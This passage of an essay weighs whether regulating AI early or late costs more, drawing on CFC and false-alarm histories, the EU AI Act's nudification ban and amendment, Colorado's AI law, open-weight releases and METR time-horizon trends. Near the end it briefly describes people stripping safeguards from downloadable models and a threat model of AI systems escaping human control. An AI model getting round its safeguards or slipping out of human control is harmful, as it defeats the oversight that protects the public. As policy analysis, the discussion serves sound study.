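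Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, when rich countries agreed to stop production by 1996. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to cut those. A UN-backed scientific panel estimated in 2022 that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

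CFCs are an almost perfect example of the information problem. Toxicologists warned about lead within a few years of its introduction to petrol, but for 46 years no one had any reason to suspect CFCs. The power problem was mild for such a common household product, because a few chemical companies made most of the world's supply and could sell the replacements, and refrigerator owners had to do very little.

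Governments signed the Montreal Protocol nearly sixty years after the invention of CFCs, but before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The delay still did harm, because the CFCs already in the air last for decades and people will live with a thinner ozone layer until they are gone.

### Where AI fits

Parson found two more kinds of risk that governments handle badly. In the first, the harm depends mostly on how people respond to a technology. An engineer who took a smartphone apart would learn nothing about its effect on teenagers' friendships or on drivers' attention. Even a simple improvement can change behaviour. When cars use less fuel, people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel saved. A regulator then has to control behaviour, which is harder than monitoring a factory and more likely to raise objections about personal freedom.

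The other kind is the weakly defined technology. Parson listed artificial intelligence as an example, along with nanotechnology, synthetic biology, cloning and several others. The public and politicians give one name to a loose collection of activities, and then argue about the name. A law that targets the named technology is likely to catch harmless activities and miss dangerous ones, or in Bennett Moses's terms, to cover both too much and too little. Researchers easily got round attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research because legislators had drawn the boundaries clumsily.

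Parson's six groups overlap and leave some risks out, as he said, and he chose the cases himself. But they suggest that "AI" is too broad a category for anyone to say whether control will come too late. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the harm is familiar, and police and banks know roughly how to respond. The effect of AI companions on lonely people depends on social response, so Parson's account predicts a long delay. A very large model in one company's data centre is closer to a reactor, because there are few sites to watch, but that changes if the company publishes the model for anyone to download.

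### Counting mistakes in both directions

A handful of cases can support almost any view of regulation, so a count of how often it came too late would be better evidence. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, came closest to making one. In 2001 it published 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos. The closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, says the editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did about it. A second volume in 2013 added 20 cases, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*. Its introduction, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), reports that in nine histories of health hazards, including lead, mercury poisoning and tobacco smoke, there was more than enough evidence for much earlier action.

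These volumes show that regulators have ignored good warnings, but they can't show how often warnings are good. The editors and their advisers picked the topics, mostly cases where somebody had ignored a warning and harm followed. A historian who finds an early warning before each of 14 disasters can't tell from those cases whether there were 20 such warnings altogether or 2,000.

The agency knew that it had left out cases of needless precaution. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples for the first volume, but received none that they considered suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

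A case counted as genuine only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk didn't exist. Reviews by international bodies were the preferred evidence, followed by national reviews and then scientific journals.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
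| No government regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, carried a warning label in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now think the mechanism is irrelevant to people. American regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria. They withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no new uses until 1983, although reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

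In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It vaccinated 40 million people before stopping the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease. By then officials had heard of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The last of the false alarms led to a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease came back as badly as the year before.

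Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that the fear of them is misplaced. But four out of 88 is not an error rate, because the 88 cases are complaints, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation, and nobody knows how many precautionary rules there were in total. Among the 32 cases where Hansen and Tickner decided that the feared risk was either real or imaginary, four, or one in eight, were false alarms. Of those four, only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restrictions on a technology, while the other two were government programmes.

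Their standard of proof also makes false alarms hard to identify. They acknowledge that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer in people. Under that standard, the question of whether a needless rule was needed can stay open forever.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made a more serious objection to an earlier version of the study. He argued that it called many risks "real" without showing that anyone had suffered harm or could have, and that it sometimes treated a statistical association as a proven cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a fact. The table does have some surprising entries, such as monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that it lists as a real risk but the US Food and Drug Administration classes as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner conceded that another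 researcher might sort the cases somewhat differently, but stood by the main result.

The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of the agency, complained in an article for the Cambridge Network that the definition ignores alarms that never led to a rule. For example, parents who refused the MMR vaccine put their children at risk, although no government restricted it. The complaint is fair about the harm false alarms can do, but it is a weaker argument against regulation, since health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout.

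Nuclear power may be a bigger omission. Critics of Hansen and Tickner's side of the debate argued that American fear of reactors had left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner replied that there had been no formal ban, that waste was a real danger, and that money had mattered more than fear. By late 1975, well before the Three Mile Island accident, power companies had deferred 122 of the 191 nuclear projects they had in 1974. That is good evidence about why the companies stopped building. But if fear accounted for even a small part of the decline, Parson's coal figures suggest it could have caused more deaths than all four official false alarms.

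Recombinant DNA isn't among the 88 either, although it arguably fits the definition. The precautions were brief and cheap, which may be why so few people complained. A list of complaints tends to miss the false alarms that regulators handled well.

Hansen and Tickner suggested several reasons why they had found so few false alarms. One was ossification, the burden of procedure that Marchant also described, which slows agencies down when a hazard is uncertain. This makes their result less reassuring. If slow procedures filter out false alarms, a government that dropped those procedures would probably raise more false alarms. The same procedures also delay action on real hazards, so they may help explain both why there were 14 disasters and why there were only four false alarms.

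The authors also thought that regulators can catch a false alarm quickly. The swine flu programme ended within a year, but the saccharin label stayed until 2000 and the irradiation freeze lasted about 15 years.

### A technology that changes within months

Late control succeeded in these cases partly because the regulated technology changed little. CFC molecules were the same in 1987 as in 1930, and petrol engines still burned petrol in 1970. The treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's discovery but still applied to the right chemicals. AI developers release new models every few months, so a rule that took 13 years and described a particular kind of model would probably arrive long after that kind had disappeared.

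Rapid change also slows learning. Parson noted that people come to understand a complex system by running a stable or standardised design, and lose some of that understanding after each major innovation. Air crash investigators can spend two years on an accident because airlines will fly the same type of aircraft for decades. A two-year investigation of an AI model might finish after almost everyone had stopped using it.

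The pace of change varies. Fraud and discrimination work in much the same way whichever model a company uses, and hospitals and banks replace their procedures far more slowly than developers replace their software. For harms like these, the history of cars and CFCs gives fairly good reason to think late control can work, provided victims can recover or receive compensation.

Early control has moved faster. The Asilomar meeting took place seven months after Berg's letter, and the official guidelines followed 23 months after the letter. Even 23 months would span several generations of AI models, but the experiments stopped soon after the letter because a small group of people agreed to stop. It is hard to tell from history whether competing companies in several countries would do the same. Mandel (2007) thought that lawyers could learn valuable lessons from earlier technologies, but that technological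 change is too varied for a complete road map.

The old cases also provide no basis for estimating the probability of a kind of harm that has never happened. Even a few decades of operation may be too short a record to judge the safety of nuclear reactors, whose designs change slowly. A year without incident with one AI model is much weaker evidence about the next, which may have new capabilities.

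## What is gained by waiting to regulate AI?

Legislators who wait can aim a rule at harm that has already happened, after seeing how much of it existing law covers. They are also less likely to write categories that technology soon makes obsolete, or to pass a bad rule that nobody later removes. Waiting keeps their choices open, a benefit economists call "option value". The record on AI up to December 2026 partly supports each of these arguments, but it mostly supports a short wait or a rule that is easy to change. The European Union took more than seven years to ban one of the most obvious harms.

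### Aiming at harm that has happened

Early rules often address the wrong danger. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that authorities in the first days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the boilers, which exploded. A legislator who waits can look at who was hurt, which product hurt them and what its maker could have done about it.

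The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, is a good test of waiting because lawmakers wrote it after years of complaints. They added it to the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and it has applied since 2 December 2026. Companies may not offer a system intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not offer any other system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, unless they have taken reasonable precautions. Users violate the ban only if they set out to make the material. The ban does not cover medical simulations, virtual fitting rooms or cartoons.

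The part of the ban about other systems probably owes most to experience. In June 2019 a programmer released DeepNude, a program that did nothing except undress women in photographs. A ban written that summer might well have covered only purpose-built apps. Then, at the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make large numbers of sexual deepfakes, including some of children (Koever, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). The ban covers Grok even though it is a general-purpose chatbot. The new rules also address open models, which anyone can download and alter. A person who removes a model's safeguards counts as the developer of a new system and is liable for it.

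Waiting improved the rule, but lawmakers could have gained most of that benefit much sooner. DeepNude's maker withdrew it within days, though copies spread. In October 2020 Sensity, a company that tracks deepfakes, reported that users of a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. Six months later the European Commission proposed the AI Act without a ban on such tools. The final text of 2024 required labels on deepfakes, which does little for a girl whose classmates share a picture they already know is fake.

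When the Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, it again left out a ban. Members of the European Parliament proposed one in their amendments, which Parliament announced in March 2026 in its publication *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May, and companies had until 2 December to comply.

Lawmakers took about eleven months to get from the Grok scandal to a ban in force, and almost seven and a half years from DeepNude. Most of the delay came before they started work, even though the evidence was already public. The information argument can justify waiting for that evidence, but not the years of delay after it was available.

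Nobody has counted the people harmed in those years. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's women. They found live fake images of only eight of the 50, all women. Another 22 had a page that put a nudification tool beside their biography or portrait. Politicians are easy to search for, but a study of this kind can't find schoolgirls. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the leading sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026. One user may account for many visits, so the figure isn't a count of victims, but it suggests that each month of delay mattered. The damage is hard to repair, because nobody can recall a picture once others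 have copied it.

On the day the EU's ban on AI "nudification" took effect, nine of the ten most popular sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a nonexistent woman or man. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. NewsIreland.EU reported that one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed (*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*, 2026). National authorities handle most enforcement, and the Austrian Green party complained that Austria had not yet named one (Grüne, 2026).

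One day is too short to test the ban. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, and according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, officials have already asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep the apps out of their stores and search results. But control has become harder since 2019, when there was one programmer to persuade. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined appeared to run on a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the sites' owners could switch to another model.

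### Using the law that already exists

Victims had some protection before the ban. In 2023 fake nudes of schoolgirls caused an outcry in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, and the following year a youth court sentenced 15 of their schoolmates to a year's probation under ordinary criminal law. Advocates of waiting say that liability, consumer and privacy law cover AI in the same way, because these laws mostly forbid results, such as injury or deceit, regardless of the tool used. Court rulings under them also help to show whether a new law is needed.

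A 2023 post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog critical of technology regulation, argues that legislators should first see whether existing rules and agencies are working, and then discuss how to fill the gaps. One of its examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which has for many years reviewed medical devices that use AI and can have dangerous ones recalled.

Courts and regulators elsewhere have also handled AI cases without an AI statute. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. In Italy, the privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data in March 2023, four months after the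 company released ChatGPT. OpenAI switched the service off there and restored it about a month later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. At the time, the AI Act was still a draft, proposed almost two years earlier.

The Italian order counts against the pacing problem, since an old law dealt with the case long before the new one did. But the nudification sites were much harder to act against. Shultz and colleagues give three reasons why existing EU law failed the politicians they studied. It applies only after the harm, it relies on victims to find and report the images, and its strictest duties fall on the largest platforms, while most of the images are on small sites, often outside the EU. Neither the EU's privacy law nor its law on online platforms sets a fixed deadline for taking images down, whereas American and British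 rules now allow 48 hours. Similarly, the Spanish court could punish the teenagers who made the pictures, but the company that sold them the tool was not on trial.

Existing law therefore works best for people like the Air Canada passenger, who knew that the airline had misled him, knew whom to sue and needed only money to put things right. A job applicant rejected by a computer program may never learn that a program was involved, so she may not sue even if she has a good claim under discrimination law. A short statute requiring employers to tell applicants when a program is involved would make existing law more useful.

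General laws also need updating. Lawyers argued for years over whether software counted as a product under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products. The directive that replaced it, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026.

### Categories that technology leaves behind

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It put others, such as screening job applicants and marking exams, in a high-risk category that required testing and documentation. Some of the rest needed only a label. This scheme suited a program built to mark exams, but ChatGPT, released 19 months later, had no particular purpose. It could mark an exam, write a cover letter or explain a medical test.

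Governments in the EU's Council had begun to discuss general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared, but its popularity made the subject urgent. Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023, and the final Act has a separate chapter on them. If the EU had passed the law in 18 months, that chapter would probably not exist. The delay gave legislators time to improve the draft, although they could also have passed the first version and amended it.

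The Act's remaining categories still attract criticism. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (Meckel, Hacker and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about quantum computing, objects that the Act presumes officials can define and contain risks in advance. That is a fair description, but some of the categories have aged well. Hiring is one example, because a program that rejects a job application has much the same effect on the applicant whichever model it uses.

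*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in mid-2024, mostly academics, policymakers and think-tank staff. They broadly agreed that an AI law's durability would depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical detail. At most two people from industry answered each of the two rounds, so the survey provides little evidence of how businesses experience an outdated category.

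Technical detail matters more when the rule is a number. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its developer then has to assess that risk and report serious incidents. The threshold is practical because developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and because only the most capable models came near it when legislators settled on it in 2023.

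But a model can improve in ways that this total misses. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a model reason for longer before it replies. Training methods also become more efficient. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needed 10^25 operations at the outset would need

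10^25 × (1/2)^(t/8)

operations after *t* months. After two years the answer is about 1.25 × 10^24, an eighth of the threshold. The estimate rests on tests of how well models predict text, so it may not hold for the abilities that worry regulators most.

The threshold still catches the leading developers, because they tend to spend the savings on training larger models. It is more likely to miss companies that reach the same ability later and more cheaply. The threshold is therefore still useful if regulators mainly want an early look at abilities that no model has had before, but it becomes less useful every year if they fear that anyone could use a model to design a weapon.

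The Act's drafters expected some of this. The Commission can change the number without a new statute, and it can apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold, for example because it has many users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not dangerous. The Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce these duties since August 2026. In the United States, a presidential order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but the next president revoked it in January 2025. California uses the same figure in a law that took effect in January 2026. The law also counts later rounds of training toward the threshold and requires state officials to recommend updates every year from 2027.

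A threshold written in 2028 would become outdated just as quickly as an earlier one, unless progress had slowed by then. The risk of obsolescence is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, or to let officials revise it, but a weaker reason to have no law.

### Do bad rules stay?

Much of the case for waiting depends on rules being hard to change once passed, since an outdated rule does little damage if legislators soon replace it. Large companies that already comply with a rule are the most likely to defend it, because they can spread the cost over more customers than a newcomer can. Legislators have new problems to deal with and little reason to reopen an old compromise.

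Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think that rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited, though they offer no figures. The Delaney Clause is not the only example. A US privacy statute of 1986 let the police read emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because storage was expensive then and a message left on a company's computer for six months looked abandoned. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant anyway. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 for a bill to change the statute, but the Senate never voted on it. Hardly any company profited from the old rule, so a crowded agenda and a few objectors can be enough to keep a rule in place. The EU's product liability directive also lasted 39 years with one notable amendment.

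People remember these laws because they lasted, so these examples can't show how often bad rules survive. The first big AI laws have been much less durable.

| Rule | Adopted | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2024 | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2024 | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
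| Colorado's duties for AI in important decisions | 2024 | February 2026 | Replaced by a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's postponement came in the same amendment as the nudification ban. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was eight months after the proposal and six days before the first high-risk duties were due. It was the Act's first substantive amendment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

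Critics of early regulation can take the postponement as an admission that the rules were premature, while defenders can take it as proof that legislators are able to change early rules. The reasons given in the amendment favour the defenders, although they show that the timetable was premature. Technical standards were late, and governments were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies, so compliance would have cost more than legislators had expected. None of this suggests that they were wrong to treat hiring or credit as risky. Michael McNamara, who helped to steer the amendment through Parliament, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the amendment extended timelines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture".

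Legislators did correct some of the substance. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, which could have put features that merely make a product more convenient in the high-risk category. They also softened a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understood AI, after businesses, especially small ones, reported that it was a burden. That duty had been in force since February 2025, so the change is the best evidence here against lock-in. The evidence is modest, though, because the duty was vague and few companies had any reason to defend it.

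It is less clear that legislators were learning from mistakes. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the amendment as part of a campaign to make Europe more competitive, and Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators saw American pressure behind it. Corrigibility, in Collingridge's sense, requires people to discover an error as well as to be able to fix it. If legislators amend a law whenever businesses or a foreign government complain, the law is easy to change, but the changes won't necessarily improve it.

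Colorado's AI law was even shorter-lived. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect. Legislators could not agree on a revision in 2025 and only postponed the start to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the law in court, and a federal court suspended its enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

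Colorado's original AI law required companies to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that the replacement drops both requirements and limits developers' liability. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and explaining them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) likens it to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US statute, so Colorado's law is now closer to the kind that advocates of waiting prefer. Colorado replaced the first version even though companies had already spent money on compliance. Baker Botts' *Colorado repeals and replaces AI Act* advised companies that had prepared for it to check whether their programmes needed updating.

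"Premature" describes Colorado's law better than the EU's, because legislators dropped its central duties. But they did so without seeing whether those duties worked, so Colorado won't learn whether the impact assessments would have caught a discriminatory hiring program. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay the replacement law as well.

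On balance, these cases are evidence against the claim that early AI rules are permanent. They don't disprove lock-in, because legislators made the largest changes before the duties applied, when few companies had anything to gain from keeping them. A harder test will be whether legislators can still change the rules once large companies have complied for several years and newcomers ask for relief.

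The high-risk duties could be postponed again before then. The Commission had wanted them to start only after it confirmed that the standards were ready. The Council and Parliament rejected that condition and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to pass another amendment or let the duties begin before the standards are ready.

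Delay also creates its own lock-in. Under the amended Act, a company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The postponement gave hiring systems 16 more months to qualify. A company that starts selling one to private employers in November 2027 may be able to sell it unchanged for years, while a rival that enters in January 2028 has to comply from the first day.

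## What is lost by waiting to regulate AI?

If a government waits to regulate AI, a rule may become more expensive or come too late to help. Companies and their customers build around the technology in the meantime, and some of their steps are irreversible, such as publishing a model for anyone to download. Waiting also doesn't produce evidence by itself, because AI companies hold most of it and decide how much to release. The case against waiting is strongest for irreversible steps. It is weaker for chatbots that run on their makers' servers, since regulators have changed digital products with hundreds of millions of users before.

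### Users, revenue and political money

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues estimated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people used the leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI, which leaves roughly 1.5 billion who do.

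These counts overstate dependence, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes could easily go back to a search engine. Users' reactions when a company withdraws a product are more revealing. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with a newer one. Users protested, including some who had come to think of the old model as a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users' attachment had delayed the change by only six months. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

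Many businesses build their products on one of a few AI models, so a restriction on one model can break products that the model's developer has never heard of. Bengio and colleagues note that fixing problems after deployment is difficult because it disrupts customers' operations.

Investors also depend on AI. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Forecasters with good track records had expected only $90 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so a rule that cut its income would now cost ordinary savers money too.

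Some of the industry's money goes into politics. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist George Stigler's explanation of why regulation often serves the regulated industry. A company with a lot at stake will work hard to influence a rule, while each of the many people the rule would protect has little reason to. Companies can gain influence without bribery because they know more about the technology than officials do and because people move between the agencies and the industry.

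Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 US elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races.

Some of the money supports regulation. In the same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums don't show which laws would have passed without them. But a legislator who proposed a strict AI law in 2022 didn't face opposing funds as large as today's, and those funds may be larger still by 2028.

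### Late controls that worked

Governments have several times changed digital products that hundreds of millions of people already used. They would rarely manage this if entrenchment were as strong as the power problem suggests.

Facebook began suggesting names for the faces in users' photographs in 2010. Illinois had already passed a law in 2008 requiring companies to get consent before recording the shape of a person's face, but enforcement came late. By 2021, more than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned face recognition on. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the Illinois law. In November 2021, it shut the system down and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people.

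Britain's code on children's online services came late, taking full effect in September 2021, when the largest social networks were more than ten years old. In the preceding weeks, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users under 18, TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late at night, and Instagram made new accounts private by default for users under 16. These changes show that a regulator can still alter the design of an entrenched product, though they don't prove that children are better off.

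In 2009 the EU began pressing phone makers to agree on a common charger. It later made USB-C compulsory for new phones from December 2024, and Apple, which had opposed the law, switched in 2023.

Late control worked partly because the companies could comply centrally. With cars, Collingridge's example, a government would have had to wait for drivers to replace millions of vehicles. A company that runs a service on its own servers can change it for every user overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The control cost of a hosted AI model, or the cost of remedying a mistake, is therefore often low for the developer, even if some customers have to rebuild what they made with it.

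But none of these rules threatened a company's main source of income. Targeted advertising, which pays for Facebook, has been much harder to change. The EU's privacy law has applied since 2018, yet in April 2025 the European Commission was still fining Meta €200 million over how it obtained users' consent to tracking. By analogy, a late rule about labels or settings for children should be feasible for AI, but one that limited the training of larger models would threaten the revenue investors are counting on, so the record of digital regulation gives much less reason to expect it to succeed.

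### Models that nobody can recall

Nobody has central control of a model once its developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. Bengio and colleagues point out that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released", that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that nobody can monitor what users do with them.

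Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. If officials had found a serious danger a week later, they could have asked Moonshot to take the files down, but other people would have kept their copies. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), estimated from benchmark scores that Kimi was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI had estimated in October, before Moonshot published Kimi's weights, that open models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

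Suppose a closed model turns out in January to be very good at finding flaws in hospital software. Its developer can block suspicious customers while hospitals repair their systems. By Raschka's estimate, a model of similar general ability would be free to download by April. The EU's amendment to the AI Act, which was quick for EU legislation, took eight months from proposal to entry into force. A legislature that starts work when it sees a danger in a closed model will probably finish after an open model poses the same danger.

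A developer can take precautions before publishing a model. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training data, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the precaution offset only a small part of the increase.

Raschka's three-month gap is an average over benchmarks, and a model may be much further behind in the ability that matters most for a particular danger. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which governments can regulate. An American or European law passed in 2024 would not have bound Moonshot in China. Open models also have large benefits, especially for researchers and for developers with little money.

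Withholding an AI model by mistake is much easier to correct than publishing one by mistake. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it for spam and disinformation. It published the weights that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The fear was probably exaggerated, but the company lost little by waiting nine months. If it had published in February and the fear had been justified, it could not have undone the release. This is a good argument for deciding about publication early, while withholding is still possible. It doesn't show that other AI rules are equally urgent.

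### What a doubling every 3.6 months means

The usual evidence that AI advances too fast for legislators comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

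If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, the number of doublings is

24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7

and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^6.7, or about 100. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026 a note by METR (2026) gave the long-run trend as one doubling every six to seven months.

| Time to pass the law | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
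|---|---|---|
| 8 months (the EU's amendment) | about 5 times | about 2 times |
| 24 months | about 100 times | about 11 times |

On the faster trend, a horizon of 27 hours would become about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work. A committee that took evidence at the start would be voting on systems that none of its witnesses had used. That is a serious problem for a rule that describes what AI can do, but a much smaller one for a rule against fraud.

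The trend has held up well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons of individual models were less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by more than a factor of two in either direction.

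A doubling is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. A model therefore improves much less when its horizon goes from three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

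Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, and estimated one model's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. The November update included tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI likewise found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results.

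The most direct challenge comes from the companies' own data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their employees' use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolation gave a length of nearly 27 hours, but by Naam's calculation the length was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google. Real work is full of unclear instructions and missing context, which test designers usually remove. Naam also found that the length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. His comparison includes almost no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures and may be ahead.

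No version of METR's time horizon measures harm. People were making fake nudes in 2019 with a program that could do nothing else, and a hiring model with a horizon 100 times longer won't discriminate against 100 times as many applicants. The amount of work that companies hand over to AI doesn't double when the horizon does, either. METR explains that a more capable model may fail half as often, but in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. Organisations also adopt new abilities more slowly than developers build them.

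Horizon and harm are probably most closely linked in hacking, because breaking into a computer is a software task whose result a program can check. But defenders can use the same models, and Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

### Harms that leave no second chance

Governments were able to tighten the Montreal Protocol after learning from the ozone hole because the damage was gradual and they could still act. Some of the harms that people fear from AI would not allow governments to learn first and act later. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If that happened, legislators might be unable to enforce a rule even if they had excellent evidence for it.

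In February 2026 the same authors judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to pose this risk, though they were improving in relevant ways. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low.

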